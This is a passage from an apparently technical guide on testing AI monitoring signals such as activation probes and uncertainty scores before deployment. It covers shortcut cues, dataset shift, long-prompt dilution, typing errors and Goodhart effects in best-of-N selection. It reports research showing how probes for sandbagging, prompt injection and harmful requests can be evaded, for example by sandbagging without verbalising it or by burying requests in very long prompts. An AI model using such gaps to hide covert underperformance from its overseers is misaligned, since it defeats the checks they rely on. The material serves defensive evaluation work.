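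### Removing the suspected cue

Sometimes the rival cause is a piece of text that reveals the behaviour. Operators can remove it, recompute the signal and compare the AUROC before and after. They should also remove the same amount of unrelated text from another copy, because shortening the text may itself make the signal worse.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 paper by Boxo and colleagues, applies this check to probes for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The instructions may tell the model to behave badly, or the model may mention the behaviour in its written reasoning, and a probe can then score well by recognising those words. When the researchers filtered out the revealing text, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38.

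They also trained models to show the behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, the sandbagging probe had an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than chance, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test. The bias probe had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.74.

Such models are valuable because a cue can be hard to remove cleanly. If operators delete the instruction to sandbag before the model runs, nothing prompts the model to sandbag. If they only hide the instruction's tokens from the probe afterwards, the activations at later tokens may still reflect the instruction, because the model has already processed it. A probe could therefore pass a filtering test and still depend on the cue.

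A confidence score can reflect the kinds of tokens in an answer as well as how sure the model is. Zhou and colleagues found that digits, symbols and punctuation had higher average confidence than words in all five models. If words averaged 12 and other tokens 18, an answer made up of 80% words would score 13.2 and one made up of 50% words would score 15, even if the model was equally sure of both. Operators can test for this by averaging over words alone. Removing a cue doesn't always matter, though. Leaving out the later pieces of long words, which are easy to predict once the first piece is there, made no consistent difference to how well confidence predicted correctness.

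A signal can still be useful if it performs much worse without the cue. If a model writes in its reasoning that it should fail the test, a probe that detects that sentence gives a real warning. But an ordinary text search might find the same sentence, and the probe could miss a model that sandbags without writing anything like it. The launch should stop if the signal no longer meets its required error rates without the cue, unless the operators have good reason to expect the cue in every case that matters.

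### Keeping the wording and changing the meaning

Deleting text works only for a cue that operators can locate in the text. A probe may instead respond to how people phrase harmful requests, which is spread across the whole sentence. To test for this, operators can rewrite each harmful request to be harmless while keeping its grammar and length. A gate that responds to harm should let the new version through.

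*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes that classify requests as harmful or harmless. On requests like those in their training data, the probes were right more than 98% of the time. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was right 84% to 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%, so the task could be done largely from vocabulary.

The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o replace the harmful content, such as by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". Finally, they had it paraphrase the harmless versions to remove the original sentence pattern. The table shows the percentage that the probes classified correctly, using HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

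| Model | Original test | Harmless, same pattern | Harmless, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

The Llama probe flagged 79% of the harmless rewrites that kept the original pattern, but only 2% of the same requests after paraphrasing. Across all the datasets, the probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the rewrites that kept the pattern. In another test, they wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

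Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, because they got similar results with three types of classifier and with activations from different layers. Their experiments don't support such a broad conclusion, because the harmless training examples came from general collections of instructions and questions, so sentence pattern was a good predictor of harm in the training data. A probe trained on harmful requests together with their harmless rewrites might learn a better signal. Operators who try this will need to test the probe on rewrites that weren't used in training.

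Operators should stop the launch if the gate flags harmless rewrites much more often than ordinary harmless requests. By the formula for error-free samples, 59 independent rewrites with no false flags would support a claim that the false-flag rate on rewrites is under 5%. They should also rephrase harmful requests without changing what they ask for, and count how many the gate then misses.

### Whether consistency is evidence of truth

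Even a signal that doesn't depend on length, difficulty or wording may track something other than truth. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) argues that most uncertainty scores measure how consistent a model is with itself. Semantic entropy does this by grouping sampled answers, while other methods compare every pair of answers and estimate the number of groups from the similarities. Neither approach checks answers against the outside world, so a model that always makes the same mistake looks certain.

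Chen and colleagues extend the argument to methods that ask a model whether its own answer is true, although it is a stretch to call those methods clustering. They exempt probes trained on labelled answers, because the labels come from outside the model.

They also show that the scores disagree with each other. For each of three methods, they listed the 10% of questions with the highest uncertainty. For each pair of lists, they then divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one. The results ranged from 0.08 to 0.22, while two random lists would give about 0.05. If all three methods measured the chance of error well, their lists should overlap much more.

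*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. Semantic entropy distinguished these from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied. The low scores are partly built into the test, because an error that never varies has almost no entropy by definition. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. If a model's varying errors fall from 30 to 10 per 100 questions while its repeated errors stay at 10, the share of errors that semantic entropy can't detect rises from a quarter to a half.

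Repeated errors can come from misleading patterns in the training data. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), researchers trained models on data in which a person's surname predicted another fact about them. When asked about people who weren't in the data, the models tended to give the answer the surname suggested. Hallucination detectors, including linear probes, performed worse as the researchers made the pattern stronger.

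The best reply to Chen and colleagues is the account by Nakkiran and colleagues of how training connects a base model's consistency with its accuracy. Their comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B suggests that training on preferences between answers weakens this connection. The base version and a version trained further on example answers were both fairly well calibrated, but a third version, also trained on preferences, was much less so.

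Operators can check for the connection without grading any answers. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. Models whose answer distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated. Farquhar and colleagues proposed semantic entropy only for detecting arbitrary errors.

Chen and colleagues point out that easy cases dominate the good average results, while the most dangerous errors are the confident ones. Both sides can be right. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives its most common answer 95% of the time on each of 1,000 questions. About 950 of those answers will be right, so consistency is good evidence of truth. But the roughly 50 wrong answers have the same confidence as the right ones, so no confidence threshold can separate them.

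The launch decision should therefore depend on the error rate among the most consistent answers, which operators can measure by marking a sample of them. For the hospital, it was 20 out of 500, or 4%. If the rate is above the target, the launch should stop until the gate has a second source of evidence. Another model can help, because models often repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. When Tan and colleagues added a probe on a second model to the probe on the first, the AUROC for repeated errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

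## Testing the signal on data unlike its training data

Operators can check whether a signal tracks length, difficulty or wording only if they think to test for it. Data from a different source can expose a shortcut nobody suspected, as the X-rays from Indiana did for the pneumonia classifier. But the result depends heavily on which data the operators choose. Published studies reach different conclusions about how well signals work when conditions change, largely because they tested different changes.

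### Listing how use will differ

A set of shift tests starts with a list of how the cases in use will differ from the marked ones. If the hospital's 1,000 marked answers came from a collection of trivia questions, the list might look like this.

| Difference | Marked cases | Cases in use | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One-line questions | Questions with a patient's records pasted in | The same questions with records before or after them |
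| Language | English | English and Spanish | Translations, plus real questions in Spanish |
| Source | One trivia collection | Several departments | Questions from each department, kept apart |
| Number of turns | A single question | Long conversations | The same question as the sixth message |
| Typing | Edited text | Messages typed in a hurry | Copies with ordinary typing errors |
| Model version | The version tested | Later updates | The whole set again after each update |

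For several of these differences, operators can test the same questions in two forms. If the gate misses 10% of wrong answers in English and 30% in Spanish, the language is the likely cause. The model may answer differently in Spanish, so someone has to mark those answers separately. Operators still need real questions from Spanish-speaking doctors, who may ask about other things.

Longer conversations also give a gate more chances to make a mistake. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets its thresholds for whole sessions, because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session. If a gate wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 40% of harmless 50-message conversations. The same study keeps related conversations together when it splits its data into training and test sets, so that the test set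 doesn't contain near-copies of training cases.

A model update matters most for a probe, because the probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one model version. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) lists monitors becoming outdated after an update as a separate problem from changes in the text.

Operators should fix the threshold and every other setting before they see any results on the new data. *DRIFT* (2026), which tests a detector of false answers, uses the same model layer throughout, because choosing the best layer for each new dataset would require information that operators don't have in advance.

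### Short requests and very long ones

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a paper from Google, gives the clearest example of a failure caused by length. The researchers trained probes on 3,175 examples, none of them very long, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on prompts that could approach a million tokens, with harmful requests placed before, after or inside large amounts of ordinary code.

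A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.7% of the short harmful requests and 99.1% of the long ones. An attention probe, which gives some tokens more weight than others, missed 10.0% of the short requests and 87.9% of the long ones. Testing either probe only on short requests would not have shown how often it missed long ones.

The averaging explains the first failure. For a prompt of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the linear probe's score is

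$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j.$$

Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 3, each token of ordinary code scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. A harmful request of 100 tokens averages 3 by itself, so the probe flags it. If the same request is in a prompt of 900,000 tokens and the rest is ordinary code, the average is −0.9996, almost the same as for the code alone, and the probe doesn't flag the prompt.

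Attention delays this dilution but doesn't prevent it. If the probe gives each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 100 harmful tokens get 91% of the total weight in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, and the score is 2.64. In a prompt of a million tokens, the same 100 harmful tokens get only 9%, and the score falls to −0.64.

The researchers tried replacing the average with a maximum. Their *MultiMax* probe has several "heads", each of which scores every token in its own way. The probe takes the highest score from each head and adds them up:

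$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{j}\; v_h^\top y_j,$$

where $y_j$ is a processed version of the activations at token $j$ and $v_h$ holds the weights of head $h$. Ordinary code can't pull a maximum down, however much of it there is. But a longer prompt gives the probe more chances to find a high score by accident. If an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the alarm, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens does so 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time.

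A compromise is to average scores over short windows and take the highest average. With windows of ten tokens, one ordinary token scoring 5 among nine scoring −1 gives an average of −0.4, which doesn't trigger an alarm, while any window inside the harmful request still averages 3. The version the researchers selected for further experiments uses attention weights within each window. The table gives error rates in percent.

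| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 |
| Attention in windows of ten tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The 20-head probe caught every long attack by flagging almost every long prompt, so its miss rate alone would have made it look perfect. The window method raised far fewer false alarms, on 10 of the 812 long harmless prompts. Training directly on long prompts worked about as well, but made training 22 times as expensive.

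Even with one weakness repaired, the window probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns. No probe or language model in the comparison was best on every kind of input.

The researchers also had to remove overlaps between their training and test data. They excluded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because these contained requests that also appeared in the short training data. Those attacks would have tested only the change in format, since their requests were not new.

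Ordinary validation data were also a poor guide to which probe would do best on shifted data. The researchers trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. For the attention probe, the one they kept had an overall test error of 3.5%, compared with 3.8% for a typical starting point and 1.8% for the one that did best on the test. Operators who retrain a probe should therefore repeat the shift tests, even if they change only the random seed.

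### Holding out whole sources

Operators can easily lengthen a prompt, but they may not know how one collection of prompts differs from another. They can still measure the effect by holding out whole collections. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The procedure is called *leave-one-dataset-out*:

1. Group the marked cases by source, and merge sources that share material.
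2. Set one source aside and train the probe on all the others.
3. Test the probe on the source set aside.
4. Repeat until every source has been the test once.

For a signal that needs no training, such as entropy, operators can choose the threshold in step 2 instead. Fomin merged two of the datasets, leaving 17, because both came from games with identical instructions to guard a password.

Ordinary cross-validation also tests the probe on prompts it hasn't seen, but it draws them at random from the same datasets as the training prompts. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. The table shows the probe's accuracy, in percent, on the six datasets with official test sets.

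| Dataset | Other prompts from it in training | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| mosscap | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| qualifire | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| enron | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| deepset | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| safeguard | 97.9 | 96.7 |

The Enron dataset contains only harmless company emails, so every email the probe flags is a false alarm. The probe flagged 0.8% of them when it had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it hadn't. A company that relied on the first figure might have got about 22 times as many false alarms as it expected.

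One likely reason is that six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A probe can classify the prompts in these datasets correctly just by recognising the dataset, much as the X-ray classifier could use the hospital. Recognising the dataset is also easy, since a separate classifier identified it from the activations with 89% accuracy. But this can't be the whole reason, because the gap between the two methods was 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that mixed malicious and harmless prompts.

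The size of the drop also varied between models. In cross-validation, the probes for all four main models had an AUROC above 0.99, but holding out datasets lowered it by 8 points for Gemma-3-27B and by 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. On InjecAgent, which hides attacks in the data an agent reads, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of attacks and the probe for the small Qwen model caught none, so operators can't rely on results from another model.

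Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including training that penalises activations which identify the dataset, giving some examples more weight, and balancing the two classes. The effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7, far too little to close the gap.

In the remedy with the largest loss, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Detection improved by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that help to detect attacks. If so, operators can't remove the shortcut without also losing information that helps to detect attacks.

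The evidence doesn't establish that shortcuts cause the gap. When Fomin disabled 14 features that looked like shortcuts, the AUROC changed by only about 0.001, perhaps because other features carried the same information. Operators don't need to know the cause to act on the gap, because the lower figure is the better estimate for a new source.

The result on held-out datasets is only an estimate of how well the signal will work on what users send. The test will be too easy if the held-out datasets resemble the training ones, for instance because the same team wrote them. It may be too hard if they are unlike anything users will send.

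### The worst source beside the average

An average over several datasets can hide a large drop on one of them. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short text after each prompt and read the activations at the end of that text. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that told the model to read the message carefully lowered the AUROC on one dataset from 0.83 to 0.63. The average AUROC over all nine datasets changed by less than half a point, because improvements on others offset most of the loss.

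The overall error rates for the Gemini probes hid an even larger difference. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and the window probe missed 3%, yet their overall error rates were 3.5% and 2.6%. The overall rate weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. That may be a sensible way to choose between probes, but it doesn't show whether long prompts are safe to release.

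Operators should report both error rates for every source, with the number of cases, and put the worst result next to the average. In Fomin's test, the probe averaged 81% accuracy across datasets but caught only 43% of the requests in HarmBench. If the gate will handle requests like those, 43% is the relevant figure.

When a gate is tested on many sources, the worst result is partly bad luck. Suppose a gate misses 10% of bad cases from every source, and the operators test it on 20 sources with 50 bad cases each. There is about a 70% chance that at least one source will show a miss rate of 18% or more. The operators can label a few hundred more cases from the worst source before they restrict the gate. If the high rate was luck, it should fall towards 10%.

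### Ordinary typing errors

A shift in the data can be small enough for a reader to overlook. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a probe on 29 datasets to detect malicious prompts, then added ordinary typing mistakes to the test messages, such as a character from a neighbouring key or the wrong punctuation mark. This changed 3.3 characters per message on average.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of malicious prompts the probe caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so it would miss 146 out of 1,000 instead of 26. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.993, so operators who tracked it alone would have seen little sign of the extra misses.

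The language model usually interpreted the messages correctly. When someone asked for the capital of "Crance", Llama replied that they probably meant France. But where the probe reads the activations, the typing error rotated them by 44 degrees, more than the 35-degree average difference between unrelated prompts. This probe reads only the last token of the user's message, and most of the typing errors were near the end. About ten tokens after an error, less than 15% of its effect remained.

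Probes that read the whole message lost at most half a percentage point when there were a few errors at the end. When every second word had an error, a probe that averages over the message lost 17 points, while attention and MultiMax probes lost about 4. Averaging also left a probe vulnerable to long prompts in Google's test. Operators need to know which of these inputs their users will produce before they choose a design.

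Two repairs worked well for the probe that reads one token. Retraining it on messages with random errors raised detection to 93.8%. Adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and reading the activations at the end of that text raised detection to 98.7%.

Neither figure applies to new sources. When David and colleagues held out whole datasets, the original probe caught only 39% of malicious prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. The added text, which had almost eliminated the problem with typing errors, raised this to only 47%. Both percentages are for prompts without typing errors, from the seven datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts.

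### A robot with a disturbed camera

The shift can also be in a system's visual input. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studies OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. The robot completed 57 of 100 tasks with a clear view, but only 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

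Mahato and Ren trained a linear probe on runs with the rectangle to recognise the last 15 or so steps before a failure. Its AUROC was 0.972 on failed runs with the same disturbance, but 0.689 on failed runs where the image instead shifted as if the camera were shaking. Part of what the probe learned applied to failures in general, but much of it seems to have been specific to the rectangle.

Even the 0.972 may be too high. The training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the score may partly reflect how similar the test scenes were to the training scenes. Mahato and Ren recommend separate tests with new starting positions, new seeds and new disturbances. They also recommend using calibration data to choose the strength of each disturbance, so that the test runs include both successes and failures.

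In their own test of changed colours, the robot didn't fail in any of the 100 runs, so the probe had no failures to predict and no AUROC could be calculated. An operator could easily record such a test as passed. Before counting any shift test as evidence, operators should check that it contains enough bad cases, using the same arithmetic as for a calibration set.

The probe also gave an average of 3.3 separate warnings per undisturbed run, even with a threshold that only 5% of steps in those runs exceeded. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because the robot often fails even with a clear view, but an operator who stopped the arm at each one would stop it about three times per task.

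### Near and far shifts

Many of these results are discouraging, but other studies report that probes generalise well. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) convincingly explain much of the disagreement in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. No two studies they surveyed used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets, and 54% tested only one type of shift from the training data. Favourable results tended to come from mild shifts.

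They trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer was right and tested them on increasingly distant data. They scored each signal by its *prediction-rejection ratio*, which measures how much the remaining answers improve as those rated least likely to be right are discarded, compared with the best possible improvement. A perfect signal scores 1, a random one scores 0, and a negative score is worse than random. The table shows results for short answers by Llama-3.1-8B. The last column uses only the probability the model assigned to its own answer. This signal needs no training, so its score is the same in every row.

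| Probe's training data | Probe on a middle layer | Probe on the last layer | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Many others, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe beat the untrained signal on familiar data. It lost to the untrained signal on every kind of unfamiliar data, as did almost every other probe that Stacey and colleagues tried on short answers. The choice of layer made a modest difference on familiar data and a large one on unfamiliar data, so testing on familiar data does little to show which layer to choose.

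The untrained signal isn't always a safe fallback. On long answers it scored −0.01, no better than guessing. The middle-layer probe scored 0.32 on long answers from familiar data but only 0.03 to 0.12 on those from unfamiliar data, so no signal was dependable for long answers to unfamiliar questions. Larger training sets gave broadly similar results.

One improvement for short answers is to rely more on the untrained signal the further a case's activations lie from the training data. This combination scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.57 to 0.61 on unfamiliar data. But it ranks a whole batch of answers at once, so a gate that handles one answer at a time would need an adapted version.

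Operators should test the signal on at least one dataset that differs slightly from its training data and at least one that differs greatly, and compare it with an untrained alternative on both. If a probe beats the alternative on data like its training data but loses on every dataset that differs, it is worth using only where new cases will closely resemble the training data.

### Probes that held up on new data

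Some probes still work on data very different from their training data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. They used roughly 8,000 training examples written by GPT-4o, then tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes, posts about mental health, attempts to misuse a chatbot in several languages, and conversations in which a model uses software tools. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91.

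GPT-4o's first examples relied too much on particular words, so the researchers had tried to remove this shortcut in advance by filtering out examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label easily. The probe still depended partly on particular words. It rated a message about carrying a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but changed its rating when they deleted "emergency".

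The test was easier than real use in some ways. Half the cases in each dataset were high-stakes, and the researchers had removed the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o also labelled the training and test data, so the probes may have learned to predict its labels rather than the actual stakes. But people agreed with those labels 87% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other (78%).

Despite an average AUROC of 0.91, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model tested. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that such probes can't be used alone where a false alarm directly affects users, but can be a good first filter before a stronger check.

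According to McKenzie and colleagues, adding 32 labeled cases from the setting where the signal would be used to the training data raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. A hospital could perhaps label 256 cases in a few days. But once operators train on cases from one department, results from that department no longer show how the signal will perform in a new one, so they need another unfamiliar source for the test.

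Artificial training examples are riskier when the target is the model's own behaviour. A company with no recordings of its model deceiving users may have to train on *off-policy* examples, text the model didn't produce in normal use, such as another model's lies or lies written on request. A probe may then learn to recognise the other writer, as the sandbagging detectors studied by Lin and colleagues did. The high-stakes results are little reassurance here, because they concern the content of conversations, not whether a model is being honest.

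Other probes have also done well on new data. In *DRIFT*, detectors trained on one set of questions and tested on another mostly had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.88 using the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 using the answer as well. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that programming probes trained on one benchmark stayed well above chance on another, and occasionally did better on the new one. Campos and colleagues tested probes across the same two benchmarks and several fell below chance, though those probes predicted something different. A good result for one probe is therefore weak evidence about another, even in the same field.

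### What passing every test leaves open

Testing a signal on data unlike its training data can show that it fails under some condition, or put an upper bound on its error rate under the conditions tested. It can't show that the signal will work under all other conditions, including untested combinations such as long prompts in Spanish.

A large number of cases can obscure how few sources there are. Suppose a probe passes on all 17 of Fomin's datasets. The 105,000 prompts give precise error rates for those datasets, but the operators have only 17 observations for judging whether the probe will work on a new dataset. By the same formula as for error-free outputs, $(1-p)^{17}=0.05$ gives $p=0.16$, so the probe might still fail on 16% of new sources. To bring this below 5%, it would have to pass on 59 sources.

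Even that calculation assumes that the tested sources are a random sample of those the gate's inputs will come from, but they are usually the ones someone has published or the operators could easily collect. Nobody can sample from a source that doesn't exist yet, such as a new kind of document or the prompts people will write once a new feature appears. People who try to evade a gate also look for inputs its tests left out, so these tests don't show how well it would resist them.

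London recommends restricting medical AI to the conditions in which it was tested. The same restriction works for this signal when a program can recognise how new data differs, such as in length or language. But a short English message from a familiar department can describe a new disease or use a new style of question, and no check of length or language would detect that.

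## What changes when outputs are chosen or trained by the signal

The tests so far measure a signal on outputs that were not selected by that signal. If a system generates 100 answers and shows the one with the best score, users see only answers from the extreme end of the range. A graded sample of ordinary answers contains few of these, so the correlation over the whole sample can be high even if the top scorers are among the worst answers. A strict threshold also lets through only extreme values. For example, one model's accuracy on a mathematics contest fell when DeepConf's filter kept fewer, more confident reasoning traces.

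### The four Goodhart effects

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise. A summary can score well because it is good or because error happened to raise its score. Choosing the top scorer out of ten favours both, so the chosen summary will usually be worse than its score suggests, though still better than average. Every imperfect proxy has this effect, but according to *Embedded Agency* (2019) it seems to be the easiest of the four to deal with, because we can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score.

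*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when extreme signal values come from conditions in which the usual relationship doesn't hold. Among ordinary answers, those with low token entropy may be more likely to be right. But an answer that repeats one sentence over and over also has very low entropy, because each next word is easy to predict. Such an answer will rarely appear among three candidates, but a system that picks the lowest-entropy answer from a thousand may choose one often.

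*Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone changes the system in a way that moves the signal but not the target. Suppose the hospital set its model's temperature, which controls how much chance affects word choice, to zero. All ten answers to a question would then be practically identical, so semantic entropy would be 0, but the answers would be no more reliable. Cardiologists made a similar mistake when they suppressed extra heartbeats.

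In *adversarial Goodhart*, someone who knows about the signal exploits it for goals that differ from those of the people relying on it. If a company pays a contractor for each generated article that passes its gate, the contractor can generate 200 versions of an article and submit the one with the highest score. The error rates that the company measured on ordinary articles will then be too low for the contractor's articles.

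### Choosing the best of many: a worked model

A small model shows how the first two effects combine. Let an output's signal be $S=Q+Z$, where $Q$ is its quality and $Z$ is noise. Both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and are independent. The system generates $N$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest signal. Its expected quality takes three steps to calculate:

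1. The variance of $S$ is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or 1.41.
2. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, and the highest of 100 averages 2.51. Multiplying by 1.41 gives the average winning signals, 2.18 and 3.55.
3. Quality and noise vary equally, so on average each contributes half of a high signal. Halving the winning signals gives an expected quality of 1.09 for the best of 10 and 1.77 for the best of 100.

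The third step uses a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With both means at zero, it is

$$E[Q\mid S=s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}=\frac{s}{2}.$$

So far, more candidates always help, although each extra one helps less.

Now let 1% of outputs be degenerate, like the endlessly repeated sentence, with a signal of 6 and a quality of −3. Only about one ordinary output in 90,000 has a signal above 6, so a degenerate output almost always wins if there is one among the candidates. Ten candidates include no degenerate output with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, and a hundred with probability 0.366. The expected quality is therefore

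$$0.904\times1.09+0.096\times(-3)=0.70$$

for the best of 10, and

$$0.366\times1.77+0.634\times(-3)=-1.25$$

for the best of 100.

| Candidates | Expected quality, no degenerate outputs | Chance of at least one degenerate output | Expected quality, 1% degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 10% | 0.70 |
| 20 | 1.32 | 18% | 0.53 |
| 50 | 1.59 | 39% | −0.22 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 63% | −1.25 |

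Selection works best with about nine candidates. With more than about 40, it does worse than picking an output at random.

The correlation between signal and quality gives little warning of this. It is 1/√2, or 0.71, without degenerate outputs. When they are included, the covariance is 0.81 and the variances are 1.08 and 2.34, so the correlation falls to 0.81/√(1.08 × 2.34), or 0.51, which is still respectable. A sample of 100 marked outputs also has a 37% chance of containing no degenerate ones.

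A threshold has the same weakness. If a gate passes every output with a signal above 1, about 4% of those outputs are degenerate. Raising the threshold to 3 to be safer increases that share to 37%.

### Experiments with learned scores

Developers often choose outputs by the score of a *reward model*, a model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when this selection is too strong, using models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large reward model's scores instead. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, generated up to 60,000 answers per prompt, and kept the answer that a small model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the large model's score for the chosen answer rose at first and then fell.

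They summarised the curve with a simple formula for the judge's score,

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d^2=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N},$$

where $d$ measures how far selection moves the outputs away from ordinary ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for instance, the peak is at $d=2.5$, which corresponds to about 1,400 candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the damage.

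Noise like that in the worked model only slows the improvement, so it can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn to prefer length, and strong selection will then pick answers that are far too long. The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because the judge was also a model, and its scores may differ from what people want.

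Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a judge of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ used to train the small reward model from 600 to 300,000. The largest improvement from selection increased linearly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which rose by only 40% when the data grew 500-fold. Their theory also implies that the number of candidates worth comparing grows roughly in proportion to the training data. By that reasoning, operators who trained a probe on a few hundred examples should be wary of using it to pick the best of several thousand outputs.

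Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With few candidates, the group with the higher average score usually wins. With many, the group whose scores vary more wins, because it produces more extreme values. If both groups follow bell curves, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

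$$N^*=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{wrong}}-\sigma_{\text{right}})^2}\right).$$

If right answers average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the best right answer and the best wrong answer both score around 6 at about 90 candidates.

Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 problem-model pairs, each with 10,000 answers. In 71% of cases, right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers varied more. With one 8-billion-parameter reward model, going from 32 to 8,192 candidates raised overall accuracy from 33.5% to 39.5%. On the problems where over-selection occurred, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. Some fall is inevitable in a group defined that way, but an operator who watched only overall accuracy would have missed it.

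They also propose a rule for stopping early. It fits two bell curves to the scores as they arrive, without needing answers marked right or wrong, and stops sampling when the formula predicts that more candidates will lower accuracy. This raised final accuracy on the affected problems from 4.9% to 8.6%, left overall accuracy almost unchanged at 39.4%, and used 28% fewer samples. The rule assumes that the higher-scoring group contains the right answers, which was true on average for 89% of the problems.

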